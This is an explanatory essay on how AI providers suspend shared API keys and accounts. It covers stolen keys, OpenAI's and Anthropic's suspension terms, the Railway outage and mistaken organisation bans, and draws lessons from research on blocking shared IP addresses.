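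When developers replace a key routinely, they install the new one, check that it works and only then cancel the old one, so users notice nothing. After a theft, the old key has to be cancelled first, and the app stops working until someone installs another. Developers can shorten this outage by keeping a spare key that the app's server switches to automatically. The spare should be stored separately from the main key, because otherwise an intruder who copied the server's settings would have both.

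A new key doesn't help if the thief can get that one too. Developers who left the old key in public code may paste its replacement into the same file. An intruder with an administrator's login can create more keys, so the company also has to look for keys and administrators it doesn't recognise. If the theft resumes under the new key, the provider should probably suspend the whole project or organisation until the company has found the leak. This would be harsh on a victim, but every hour of delay could add more than $100,000 to the bill.

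Separate keys and projects reduce the damage. If the thief has only the free project's key, cancelling it doesn't affect the 5,000 paying users. OpenAI also lets project keys have an expiry date, which helps when someone forgets a key on an old laptop.

A spending limit can help even while everyone is asleep. Suppose the free project has a limit of $15,000 a month and has already spent $5,000 when the thief arrives. At the pace of the Mandiant case, the thief would use up the remaining $10,000 in about five minutes. If the limit stops requests rather than just sending an alert, the free users also lose access, but the company loses $10,000 instead of $1 million.

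### Grounds for suspension

Anthropic can suspend all or part of a customer's access if it "reasonably believes" that the customer or any of its users is breaking the usage policy. One abuser among the writing app's 20,000 users is enough, and a reasonable belief is sufficient even if it turns out to be wrong. The same clause, I.3.a, also allows suspension for attacks on the service, legal prohibitions, a large increase in the cost of serving the customer, or a supplier cutting Anthropic off.

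The clause doesn't require Anthropic to try a narrower measure first. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer fixes the problem, but it doesn't promise to give notice before the suspension. It also accepts no liability for anything the customer loses from the suspension, including data and profits.

Clause 8.2 of OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lets OpenAI suspend a customer in three cases: the law requires it, the customer has violated the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or suspension is necessary to deal with a "Security Emergency". OpenAI agrees to make reasonable efforts to "narrowly tailor" a suspension to what the emergency requires.

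The agreement defines a security emergency more broadly than the name suggests, as any use that could reasonably result in a security risk, a credible risk of harm, infringement of someone's rights, or legal liability. A request for help with a poison would qualify, and pasting in a chapter of someone else's novel might too. This lets OpenAI suspend customers in more cases, but it also means OpenAI must try to keep the suspension narrow in more cases. For the writing app, a narrow response would presumably mean blocking the abuser's identifier. If the app sends no identifiers, suspending the key may be the narrowest response that works.

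The promise of narrow action mentions only emergencies, so it may not apply when OpenAI suspends a customer for violating its policies. OpenAI's earlier business terms allowed suspension only for "repeated or material" policy violations, and the May 2025 agreement dropped that qualification. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-generated summary of a version dated 1 January 2026, lists essentially the same three grounds.

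The US government got better terms. In the version OpenAI agreed with the General Services Administration, a policy violation alone is no longer grounds for suspension. OpenAI may suspend a government customer only if the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, and only for as long as reasonably necessary. Federal purchasing rules may explain some of these changes, but the changes show that OpenAI can run its service without the broader power, at least for a customer it trusts.

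The writing app would have trouble recovering its losses from either provider. OpenAI's agreement generally excludes lost profits unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. Before starting arbitration, a customer must try for up to 60 days to resolve the dispute informally with OpenAI, or up to 45 days with Anthropic. Anthropic's agreement doesn't stop a customer from seeking an urgent court order, however.

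Termination can cost the customer more than suspension. If the customer has committed to a minimum spend and OpenAI ends the agreement because of a breach, the unpaid part becomes due immediately, so the customer could owe a large sum for access it can no longer use.

### Railway, May 2026

The best-documented recent suspension that affected many innocent users involved Railway's Google Cloud account, not an AI key. Railway runs other developers' websites, programs and databases, partly on computers it rents from Google Cloud. It has over three million users and spends at least $10 million a year with Google, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026).

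On 19 May 2026, an automated Google system suspended Railway's main account. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) puts the suspension at 22:20 UTC and the return of account access at 22:29, nine minutes later. But its timeline also has Railway's alarms going off at 22:10, so the suspension may have lasted closer to 20 minutes.

Railway's service took much longer to recover. Google's suspension had stopped Railway's machines and made its disks inaccessible, and restoring the account didn't bring either back. The last disks were accessible again at 23:54, and the network was back at about 01:30. Users couldn't open Railway's dashboard until 02:55, and Railway considered the outage over at 06:14, about eight hours after it began.

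The outage also affected programs on machines that Google didn't control. Railway's own machines and those it rented from Amazon kept running throughout, but Railway's network relied on a system in Google Cloud to find each customer's program. The network's saved copy of those locations began to expire at 22:35, and after that visitors couldn't reach programs on the other machines either.

As Railway recovered, its restarting systems sent GitHub, a service for storing code, a burst of repeated requests. GitHub responded by throttling Railway. Many Railway users log in through GitHub, so the throttling kept some of them from logging in, even though they had done nothing wrong.

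Khanduri and De Arkland say Google's action affected many accounts and that Google didn't contact individual customers beforehand. TechRadar learned that Google was responding to a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned affected users that they might lose access. Both could be true if Railway wasn't among the users Google warned, or if a warning went to an inbox nobody read.

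It is also unclear whether any of Railway's users were mining cryptocurrency. If they were, Google did what an AI provider does when it suspends a shared key because of one abuser. Otherwise, Google's system made a mistake. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* reports that nothing Railway did caused the suspension, but also that Google hadn't publicly explained it.

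Restoring an AI key should usually be much easier than restoring a cloud account. The writing app sends each request separately and has no machines or disks at the provider to restore, so its next request could succeed as soon as the suspension ended. Apps that keep files or customised models with the provider might have more trouble. An app with a backlog of thousands of jobs could also hit its rate limit when it came back, as Railway did with GitHub.

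An AI app can still have hidden dependencies like Railway's. If a discussion site uses a model to screen every comment before publishing it, suspending the key could stop all comments, including those from people who have never knowingly used AI.

Railway responded by making itself less dependent on Google. It plans to use Google Cloud only as a backup and to let its network find customers' programs without Google Cloud. Khanduri and De Arkland take responsibility for designing a system that one supplier could bring down, but they don't announce any new measures against abusive users. That is understandable if Railway did nothing wrong, but Railway's greater independence leaves Google with less influence over it the next time there is a real abuser.

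This can happen to smaller companies repeatedly. SSLMate helps companies manage their websites' security certificates and needs Google Cloud mainly to connect to its customers' accounts there. agwa.name's *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (2025) reports that Google suspended this access without notification once in 2024 and on two consecutive Fridays in 2025.

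### Two companies that lost Claude

On 18 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts that employees of Belo, a Latin American payments app, used for their work. The case shows how Anthropic handled an innocent organisation, but not what would have happened to Belo's customers if Anthropic had suspended a key that the app relied on.

In a notice reproduced by Financial Express, Anthropic said that automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. The notice didn't identify the policy or the signals. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained publicly that the only way to appeal was through a Google Form.

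Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after Molina's complaint spread online, according to Mint. Molina called the suspension an apparent false positive, and Anthropic emailed to say it had investigated the appeal and to apologise for the inconvenience. Molina credited Twitter with getting the accounts restored. The appeal form alone may have been enough, but a company whose complaint attracted less attention might have waited longer.

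Belo also had access to Gemini, Google's AI model, but Molina said that switching would mean losing conversation histories and the connections staff had built between Claude and their other tools. Having a second provider therefore reduced the damage but didn't remove it. If people reviewed the signals, as the notice said, their review didn't prevent the mistake. A reviewer who sees only the messages a classifier flagged may easily miss that they come from an ordinary payments company.

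An employee of an agricultural technology company described a similar suspension that month. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme wrote that about 70 colleagues woke up on a Monday to emails saying that Anthropic had suspended their accounts. Each email read like an individual ban, and they realised only after talking to each other that Anthropic had suspended the whole organisation. A day and a half later, they had heard nothing back. This is one anonymous account, and Anthropic's side of it isn't public.

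The company also had a separate API account whose keys kept working, so any product that relied on them would have been unaffected, as a narrow suspension should ensure. But the same administrators ran both accounts, and because Anthropic had banned their email addresses, they couldn't see the API account's usage or bills. If someone had stolen one of those keys, the administrators might have been unable to notice the theft or cancel the key.

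When a provider suspends an organisation, it should stop the organisation's requests but let the administrators keep reading their records. Otherwise it may demand that the writing app find an abuser while withholding the logs needed to do so. If the provider suspects the administrators, it can make the records read-only.

### How often Anthropic reverses its bans

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which has the latest figures, reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (in a later update) and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025.

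| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | about 3 |
| July to December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. It may have been making more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. It may also have banned many more accounts that resellers had created in bulk, along with some ordinary users' accounts.

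The figures don't measure how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 reversals are only 0.37% of the bans, but about 96% of banned accounts never appealed. Many of those accounts probably belonged to people who knew they had broken the rules, while some innocent people may have given up or opened a new account. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. That is probably far too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal.

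The figures are even less useful for shared keys, because Anthropic doesn't separate individual accounts from organisations. If it counts only accounts, suspending the writing app might add one to the total, just as banning a spammer would, even though 20,000 people would lose access. A provider could make its figures much more informative by reporting how many API organisations it suspended, for how long, and how many suspensions it reversed. It could also estimate how many end users were affected, at least for customers that send identifiers.

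OpenAI has suspended some accounts by mistake too. In a post quoted in PulseAugur's *OpenAI suspends user accounts by mistake*, it attributed the suspensions to "an issue". In November 2026, several ChatGPT users complained of sudden bans, according to ITHome's *曝 ChatGPT 突现封号风波，200 美元 Pro 用户也遭殃*. One said OpenAI had linked their account to a closed account they had never owned, and rejected their appeal in about an hour. ITHome couldn't establish whether these bans were mistakes, and OpenAI hadn't said how many people were affected.

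### What end users lose

If a provider suspended the writing app for 15 hours, about 21,000 requests would fail. Most of these failures would do little harm. For example, someone might have to shorten a cover letter by hand. But a few users might miss a deadline, and someone who relies on the app because of dyslexia or poor English could lose much more. Even an hour's suspension could matter to blind people who use an app that describes photographs.

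Users may also lose access to their existing work. InfoQ reports that during Railway's outage, customers couldn't retrieve their database backups because the dashboard was down. The writing app stores drafts on its own servers, so suspending the key shouldn't affect them, but users couldn't reach them if the developers built the app not to open without a working model. It would be much better to let users read and export their documents while the writing features are off.

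The provider won't tell these users what has happened, because it doesn't have their email addresses and sends its notice to the operator. A user may see an error message, assume their phone is at fault and waste time reinstalling the app. Even an honest operator may be slow to explain, since it may not know the reason or may not want to tell users that its provider suspects it of abuse.

They can't appeal to the provider either. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells people to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, but the writing app's users have no Anthropic account to log in to. Anthropic also lets banned users of its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans log in to export their data, but this doesn't help someone whose data is in another company's app.

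The May 2025 agreement expressly gives third parties no rights, so a user of the writing app couldn't sue OpenAI under it for failing to keep a suspension narrow. Paying users may be able to get a refund from the operator, depending on its terms and local consumer law, but free users may get nothing.

The operator can protect its users by arranging a second provider in advance. Many models can shorten a paragraph well, so the writing app's users might barely notice the switch. An app whose developers spent months adjusting its prompts to one model would handle the switch less well. The abuser would also keep their access, so the misuse would continue through the second provider unless the operator had removed them.

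Users are worse off if the writing app buys its access through a gateway. The provider notifies the gateway, which may be unable to tell its customers much, and the app may first learn of the suspension when its own users complain. Railway's outage similarly affected people who weren't its customers, since many of the programs it runs have users of their own. One Railway customer told InfoQ's readers that it had made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

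### How strong the threat is

For a small company that depends on one provider, few threats are stronger than losing its key. The writing app could lose paying users within days, and a start-up without savings might not survive a month. An operator that has ignored milder penalties would probably act if it thought suspension was likely.

Threatening to cut off a key usually gives the provider more influence over the operator than actually doing it. Once the key stops working, the operator has to restore its product quickly, and switching to a competitor may be faster than satisfying the provider. If the operator switches, the provider loses that influence, and the abuser may still be using the app.

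A provider can keep some influence over the operator by stating exactly what would end the suspension. Suppose it tells the writing app's operator that access will return as soon as the operator closes account 48213 and starts sending identifiers. The operator could do both in a day or two, which may be faster than moving to another model. If the provider says only that the app has violated its policies, the operator has more reason to leave.

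If a provider explains that it suspended an app for ignoring three warnings, other operators also have a reason to answer theirs. After Belo's suspension, Molina publicly advised companies not to depend on a single provider. That was sensible, since he couldn't have predicted the suspension, but companies that follow his advice have less to fear from the next threat of suspension.

Large customers can more easily resist a threat of suspension. If the writing app pays $15,000 a month for the model, a week's suspension costs the provider about $3,500 in fees. For a customer that pays $50 million a year, it costs nearly $1 million, and the customer may permanently take its business elsewhere. Both sides know this, so a large customer has some reason to doubt the threat. It may also have already negotiated much of the threat away, as the US government did.

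Railway's size didn't protect it from Google's automated system, but may have helped it regain access faster. Railway contacted its account manager and regained access within minutes, although it complained that Google took nearly an hour to engage. Belo used a form and waited more than 15 hours. Two cases at different companies don't prove much, but if a provider corrects its mistakes more slowly for small customers, the same error will do more harm to those customers' users.

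Suspending one account hardly threatens a relay, since a network with 20,000 accounts would lose about 0.005% of its capacity. Closing thousands of linked accounts on the same day would do real damage, because the relay would have to replace them while its buyers demanded refunds.

Suspending a stolen key puts no pressure on the thief, who loses nothing of their own. It may give the customer it was stolen from a reason to store keys more carefully, but a bill for the stolen calls already does that. Keeping the customer suspended after it has replaced the key and fixed the leak would only punish its users.

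## What blocking shared IP addresses has shown

Providers have published little about the innocent people affected when they suspend a shared key. Websites have faced a similar choice for much longer with IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. A website can block an address that sends spam or vandalism, but thousands of other people may share it. Researchers have measured how many people these blocks affect and how many abusers they stop, and websites have tried several ways to spare innocent users.

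### How strangers share an address

The older kind of IP address, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the registries that hand them out had used up their free supply by the early 2010s. The newer kind, IPv6, has more than enough, but much of the internet still depends on IPv4. Many internet providers therefore use *carrier-grade NAT* (CGNAT), equipment that puts many subscribers behind one public IPv4 address. (NAT stands for network address translation.)

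Suppose someone opens a website on a phone at home. The router replaces the phone's private address with the household's. The internet provider's equipment then replaces the household's address with a public one, such as 203.0.113.7, and attaches a port number, such as 40123. The website replies to that address and port, and the provider's equipment looks up the port in a table to find the household. A neighbour's request also leaves from 203.0.113.7, but with a different port.

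A website that identifies users only by IP address can't tell apart two neighbours who share one. If one of them tries hundreds of stolen passwords and the website locks out their address, 203.0.113.7, for an hour, the other's first login attempt in that hour will fail. Ford, Boucadair and colleagues warned of this in *Issues with IP Address Sharing* (2011) and concluded that such lockouts "simply will not work" once sharing became widespread.

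Websites can also block a range of neighbouring addresses, usually because an abuser keeps moving from one to another. A common size is 256 addresses. If 500 subscribers shared each address, blocking the range would affect 128,000 subscribers.

### Blocks on a website's address

Governments and courts sometimes block a server's address instead, to keep people from visiting a website. In August 2022, an Austrian court ordered internet providers to block 11 addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other companies' websites. According to Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022), copyright holders wanted to block 14 websites, but the order made thousands of sites unreachable in Austria over two days.

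Websites share addresses even more heavily than people do. Cloudflare looked up 255 million domain names and found that fewer than ten addresses were enough to reach about 51 million of them. Cloudflare has a business interest in opposing blocks on shared addresses, but the European Court of Human Rights has also found fault with one. In 2020, it ruled against Russia for blocking a lawful website that shared an address with a banned one.

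Suspending the writing app's key is more like blocking a CGNAT address, because many people's requests arrive under one identifier and the provider refuses them all. Suspending a gateway's key also partly resembles the Austrian order, because it takes unrelated apps away from people who may never have heard of the gateway.

### Cloudflare's study of shared addresses

Cloudflare handles traffic for so many websites that it can compare how they treat shared and unshared addresses. It first had to identify the shared addresses, since nothing in a request shows whether its address is shared. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, October 2025) describes how this was done.

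The researchers began with addresses whose type they could establish in other ways. Small measuring devices on more than 9,000 home and office connections traced the path to their own public addresses, and a stop inside the range reserved for CGNAT showed that the address was shared. Some internet providers also put "cgnat" in the names they register for their addresses. The researchers subscribed to several virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to hide their location or protect their privacy, and recorded the addresses they received. *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, a set of slides by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, gives totals of 215,770 CGNAT addresses, 179,448 belonging to VPNs and similar services, and 878,560 without large-scale sharing.

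The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise each type from its traffic. It relied mainly on measures of variety, such as the number of different browsers and destinations, because a single busy program can send as many requests as a crowd of users, but its requests tend to look alike. On addresses it hadn't seen in training, the classifier was right 98% of the time, compared with about 69% for calling every address unshared. On independent data, including some from a mobile operator, its accuracy was 96%.

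Cloudflare also estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot. Bots sent 4.8% of requests on the median CGNAT address and 4.7% on the median address without CGNAT. The averages differed more, at 7% with CGNAT and 13.1% without, because some unshared addresses sent only bot traffic. Yet the websites that use Cloudflare, which set their own rate limits, limited CGNAT addresses three times as often as addresses without CGNAT.

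The volume of traffic probably explains much of this. Giotsas and colleagues found that CGNAT addresses sent 16 times as many requests as unshared ones. At that ratio, if an ordinary address sends a website six requests a minute, a CGNAT address sends 96. If the website allows each address 100 a minute, the person with the ordinary address could send 16 times as many requests and stay under the limit, but a 5% increase would put everyone behind the CGNAT address over it.

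The limits in the study may still have been useful. A website with little capacity may need to slow a busy address whoever is using it, and bots aren't the only source of abuse. The bot figures also come from Cloudflare's detector, so they depend on how accurately it classifies mixed traffic. But if the detector is roughly accurate, the websites were restricting shared addresses more often without good evidence that their users behaved worse.

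### Who shares the most

Registries allocated the largest blocks of IPv4 addresses decades ago, mostly to organisations in North America and Europe. Countries where many people came online later, especially in Africa and South Asia, have fewer addresses per user. Their internet providers depend more on CGNAT, and many people there connect mainly through mobile networks, which use it heavily. Giotsas and Fayed also found more distinct browsers and devices per CGNAT address in Africa than elsewhere, which suggests that more people share each address.

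Li and Freeman (2020), in *Towards A User-Level Understanding of IPv6 Behavior*, examined a random 0.1% of the addresses from which people used Facebook during one week of April 2020 and found one IPv4 address with 830,000 users. In a separate sample, Telkom Indonesia's network accounted for 22% of the IPv4 addresses that probably had more than 10,000 users each, and the networks of Axiata, Indosat and Vodafone India accounted for another 10%.

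A website can therefore apply the same rule to every address and still block far more innocent people in Indonesia than in Canada. Someone blocked while using a VPN can turn it off, but CGNAT subscribers can't easily avoid the block, because their internet provider put them behind CGNAT without asking and most of them don't know it is there.

### What blocklists catch

Many networks rely on *blocklists*, shared lists of addresses that someone has connected with spam or attacks, to decide which addresses to block. In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) checked 151 public blocklists over 83 days to see how many of the listed addresses were used by more than one person.

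To find addresses with several users at once, the researchers used BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose programs answer short messages from unknown computers. If two programs answered at the same time from the same address but with different ports and identity codes, at least two people were probably sharing that address. To find addresses that pass from one subscriber to another, they used records from measuring devices whose addresses changed at least once a day.

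About 60% of the blocklists contained at least one address shared through NAT, and about 53% contained at least one that was reassigned between users. The researchers' other figures suggest a smaller problem. They identified 29,700 shared addresses among 2.2 million listed ones, or about 1.3%. They detected only two users behind most of the shared addresses, and at most 78 behind any one.

The true numbers are certainly higher, perhaps much higher, because the method counts only people who were using BitTorrent at the same moment. If an address had 500 subscribers and two were sharing files, the method would count two users. The search for changing addresses covered mainly Europe and North America, so it missed many of the places where addresses are scarcest.

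Shared addresses stayed on blocklists for ten days on average, and addresses that were reassigned between users stayed for three. Some stayed for 44 days, the full length of the longer of the study's two measurement periods. If an address changes hands every day, even a three-day listing mostly harms people who had nothing to do with the abuse, because the abuser has already moved to another address.

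Ramanathan and colleagues surveyed 65 network operators and found that 59% used blocklists to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered questions about shared and changing addresses, 56% thought address sharing through carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT) made the lists less accurate, and 76% thought changing addresses did. The researchers suggest blocking shared addresses despite the harm to innocent users when a flood of traffic threatens to knock a service offline, but only delaying suspicious email from those addresses.

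### Widening a block

IPv6 addresses are so plentiful that each device can have its own, or even a new one every day. In Li and Freeman's data, 95% of IPv6 addresses had a single user in a day, compared with about a third of IPv4 addresses. A website can therefore block an abuser's IPv6 address with little risk to anyone else, but the abuser may have a different address the next day. Blocking a wider range of addresses can stop them for longer, but it may also block their neighbours.

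Engineers write the size of an address range as the number of leading binary digits its addresses share. An IPv6 address has 128 digits, so "/128" means one address. A /64 contains every address with the same first 64 digits and often covers one home or office. A /56 is 256 times as large.

Li and Freeman tested this trade-off by simulation. For each address or range, they calculated the share of its Facebook accounts that were abusive on one day. They then worked out which users Facebook would have affected the next day by blocking every address or range above a certain share.

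| What is blocked | Share of abusive accounts that triggers a block | Abusive accounts caught the next day | Innocent users hit, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One IPv6 address | Any | 14.3% | 9,000 |
| One IPv6 address | Over 10% | 13.0% | 100 |
| IPv6 range (/64) | Any | 21.2% | 9,000 |
| IPv6 range (/64) | Over 10% | 19.8% | 2,000 |
| One IPv4 address | Any | 65.8% | 271,000 |
| One IPv4 address | Over 10% | 9.7% | 1,600 |

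With the 10% threshold, widening the block from one IPv6 address to a /64 catches about 50% more abusers but blocks 20 times as many innocent people. At a /56, the trade-off is about as bad as for IPv4. Blocking every IPv4 address with any abuse would catch most of the abusers but also cut off more than a quarter of everyone else.

The threshold for blocking matters as much as the width of the address range blocked. For single IPv6 addresses, blocking only those where more than 10% of accounts were abusive cut the harm to innocent users by almost 99% and still caught nearly as many abusers. Most of the harm had come from blocking a few very crowded addresses. The same threshold worked much less well for IPv4, because abusers there usually share an address with many innocent users. Nearly three-quarters of the IPv4 addresses with an abusive account also had more than ten innocent users that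 day.

These figures cover one week at Facebook, which was already removing most abusive accounts within a day, so abusers elsewhere might be easier to catch a second time. IPv6 has also spread since then. According to *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025), nearly half of Google's users could connect over IPv6 by 2025, compared with about a third of Facebook's in 2020. But it carried only about 8% of the traffic at a large internet exchange in Amsterdam, so blocks on crowded IPv4 addresses remain a problem.

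Widening a block is especially risky when a website doesn't know how an internet provider divides up its addresses. On a mailing list about network abuse, Hogewoning (2011) pointed out that some subscribers get a /64 and others a /48, which is 65,536 times as large. A website that assumed the larger size could block 65,000 customers while trying to stop one.

### Telling the people behind an address apart

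If a website could see which subscriber sent each request, it wouldn't have to block the others. The simplest way to identify the subscriber is to record the port number and exact time of the request, so the internet provider can look up who was using that port. But the website needs the provider's help, and on a crowded address, even a small difference between their clocks can lead the provider to the wrong household. Ford and colleagues note that if nobody recorded enough detail, the provider may have to give the authorities the names of everyone who was connected at the time.

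The internet provider's equipment could instead attach a code for each subscriber, much as an app can attach an end-user identifier for an AI provider. *Analysis of Potential Solutions for Revealing a Host Identifier* (Boucadair, Touch and colleagues, 2013) compared nine ways of doing this and didn't recommend any of them.

Most of the methods had practical problems. Routers often discard packets that contain unfamiliar options. Adding the code to web requests generally doesn't work for encrypted traffic, because the internet provider can't alter it. Another method breaks the connection if the website doesn't support it. Adding the code to the first packet of a connection failed on only about 0.1% of the 100,000 most popular websites, but it works only for some kinds of traffic.

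The internet provider could also give each subscriber a fixed set of ports and tell websites how large the sets are. But providers use CGNAT because addresses are scarce, and with 2,048 ports per subscriber, at most 32 subscribers could share an address. A provider with 500 subscribers per address would need about 16 times as many addresses.

Even a code that arrives safely may be false, because a dishonest sender can copy someone else's. Codes also reduce the privacy that sharing an address provides. Boucadair and colleagues therefore recommend codes that are unique only behind one address and that change over time, although changing them weakens any block based on them.

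### Wikipedia's exceptions

Wikipedia lets people edit most articles without an account, so its volunteer administrators have a lot of experience with blocking addresses. In 2007, network engineers discussed how all of Qatar apparently reached the internet through one address, which Wikipedia had blocked because of abuse. Abrahamsson (2007), in *NATting a whole country?*, replied that the block stopped only anonymous editing, so people in Qatar could still read articles, and edit them after logging in.

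Administrators can still impose this kind of block, which Wikipedia's essay on blocking IP addresses recommends for persistent vandalism from a shared address. The essay advises limiting most other address blocks to a few hours and describes range blocks as a last resort. It suggests that before blocking a large range, administrators ask one of the few volunteers with access to users' addresses to check who else would lose the ability to edit. Administrators can also stop people on a range from creating accounts while still letting them edit.

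Some blocks also stop logged-in users, usually because an abuser keeps creating accounts. Since 2008, trusted Wikipedia users have been able to get permission to edit despite such a block, according to *IP block exemption* (2008), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost. This helps people with a good record there, but a newcomer behind a blocked address has had no chance to earn one.

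Wikipedia also uses the kind of code that internet providers struggle to add. A proxy, a server that forwards other people's requests, can include the original address in a line called X-Forwarded-For. Anyone can write a false address in that line, so the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, keeps a list of proxies it trusts and ignores the line from others. The list includes Zscaler, a security company that forwards the web traffic of other companies' employees. Someone wrote in a request on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's system for tracking technical problems, that more than 50,000 users might be behind a single Zscaler server. A block still appeared almost two months after Wikimedia had added Zscaler's addresses, and it isn't clear why.

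The essay tells administrators to contact organisations that deal with abuse themselves before imposing anything more than a short block, and to be generous about lifting blocks on those that cooperate. It lists only a few such organisations, including British Telecommunications and the University of Adelaide.

These precautions haven't prevented large blocks. *Proxy blocks* (2022) describes an automated program that finds and blocks proxies on the English Wikipedia. In August 2021, the program began blocking services that send strangers' traffic through ordinary people's home connections. Proxy blocks rose from 78,000 in July to more than 440,000 in August. Many of these were repeated short blocks on the same addresses, so they covered far fewer addresses. The blocks often stopped logged-in users too.

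If one subscriber's device joins such a service, a block can apply to everyone behind the same CGNAT address. A post on Wikimedia's blog, *proxy blocks equity and growth* (2022), names editors in Ghana and T-Mobile customers in the United States among those affected. The number of blocks doesn't show how much vandalism the blocks prevented or how many people gave up trying to edit, so it is hard to say whether the program did more good than harm.

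The Signpost's *News and notes* (2025) reported that from 4 November 2025, the English Wikipedia would hide logged-out editors' addresses from everyone except administrators and people with special permission. This protects the editors' privacy, but it leaves fewer volunteers able to notice that an address behind disruptive edits belongs to a school or a mobile network.

### Spam lists that punish the neighbours

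Some spam blocklist maintainers have deliberately blocked innocent people to pressure a network operator. They start with the spammer's address. If the operator does nothing, they add neighbouring addresses, and perhaps eventually the operator's whole range. Mail servers that use the list then reject messages from the operator's honest customers, who complain or leave.

Suppose an operator has a spammer who pays $1,000 a month and 255 honest customers who pay $50 each. If the blocklist contains only the spammer's address, the operator has little reason to act while the spammer keeps paying. But if it includes every customer's address and more than 20 honest customers leave, the operator loses more revenue than the spammer brings in.

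This applies the theory of collective sanctions to email, and there don't seem to be good measurements of how often it works. The honest customers can't stop the spammer, and some can't easily change operators. An operator that wants to keep the spammer can move them to new addresses. The pressure can also fall on a business that doesn't know which customer is responsible.

That is quite likely with CGNAT. Abusix, which sells tools for dealing with network abuse, says internet providers often lack the staff and the will to police their subscribers, because doing so hurts profits and annoys customers. Abusix benefits from describing the problem as difficult, but even a willing provider can't find the subscriber if an abuse report leaves out the port or the exact time.

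Blocklists can still make an operator look more closely at its customers. In May 2025, one operator asked other network engineers why blocklists were suddenly listing so many of its CGNAT addresses. Dobbins (2025), in *Sudden surge in CGNAT blacklisting*, suggested that some customers might be letting proxy services use their connections, perhaps without knowing it. He warned that new addresses might be listed too, and hoped that the operator's terms banned reselling. It isn't clear whether anyone had widened a listing on purpose, or whether the operator removed any customers.

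### Lessons for API keys

Before acting on a key, a provider should estimate how many people use it. Cloudflare's classifier suggests that the variety of requests is a better guide than their volume. The writing app's twenty thousand users will send requests in many styles and on many subjects, while one program running in a loop probably won't. The provider could also ask how many users there are. If Anthropic's profiles for resellers' customers included a rough number of users, Anthropic would be less likely to mistake a company for one consultant, an error much like the one Hogewoning warned about.

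Very large keys should be handled separately. On Facebook, a small number of crowded addresses caused most of the collateral harm from IPv6 blocks, and a simple threshold removed nearly all of it. An AI provider that suspends keys automatically could instead send any key with more than, say, 1,000 users to a person for review. This would require few reviews if most keys are small. The provider would still need a way to stop individual users who abuse the large keys.

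Rate limits should also grow with the number of people sharing an address or key. The websites in Cloudflare's study seem to have treated many users as one very busy person, and a provider that throttles a whole API key can make the same mistake.

If the writing app's abuser keeps returning under new accounts, the provider could adapt Wikipedia's blocks on anonymous editing and new accounts. It could temporarily refuse requests with user identifiers it hasn't seen before, while continuing to serve the rest. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to offer this. If the app gains 20 users a day, a three-day block on new identifiers would affect about 60 new users and perhaps a few existing users who rarely use the app, instead of all 20,000. It wouldn't stop an abuser who had prepared several accounts in advance, and it would be useless if the app sent a new identifier for every visit.

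Blocks should expire when an identifier may pass to someone else, as an IP address can pass from one internet subscriber to another. An account number in the writing app normally belongs to one person for good, so a block on it need not expire for this reason. But if the app gives a departed user's number to a new customer, the new customer inherits the block. The app can avoid this by never reusing numbers.

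A provider could also keep a list of intermediaries whose identifiers it has good reason to trust, as Wikimedia does with proxies. It might add the writing app after a few months in which blocked users stayed blocked and the app's answers to warnings proved accurate. The provider could then promise to act against individual users first. This would reward honest operators, though a new company would have to operate for a while before benefiting.

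Large intermediaries would find it easier to get on such a list, which could make them larger. *Best Practices for Blocking Clients by IP Address* (Nottingham, 2026), a draft proposal for internet standards, warns that address blocking can encourage centralisation in a similar way. If small apps lose their keys more often than large gateways do, developers will have reason to move to a gateway, and any later action against the gateway will affect more people.

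The people who share keys may also be poorer than those who don't. Someone who can't afford a subscription, or has no payment card the provider accepts, may depend on a free app whose thousands of users share one key. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI, and the evidence about IP addresses doesn't prove it. A provider could check by comparing the countries of users affected by its key suspensions with those of all its users, at least for apps that report their users' countries.

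### Where the comparison breaks down

A website usually has no relationship with the internet providers its visitors use. Boucadair and colleagues thought that agreements between every internet provider and every online service would be too burdensome to maintain. An AI provider, however, has an agreement with every customer that holds a key. It knows whom to contact and can set conditions for continued access, so it has less excuse for punishing everyone behind a key just because it can't identify the person misusing it.

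The AI provider can also require identifiers much more easily. The intermediary writes each request itself, so it can add an identifier with little work, and encryption doesn't prevent this. An internet provider that wants to identify its subscribers to websites may have to change its network equipment.

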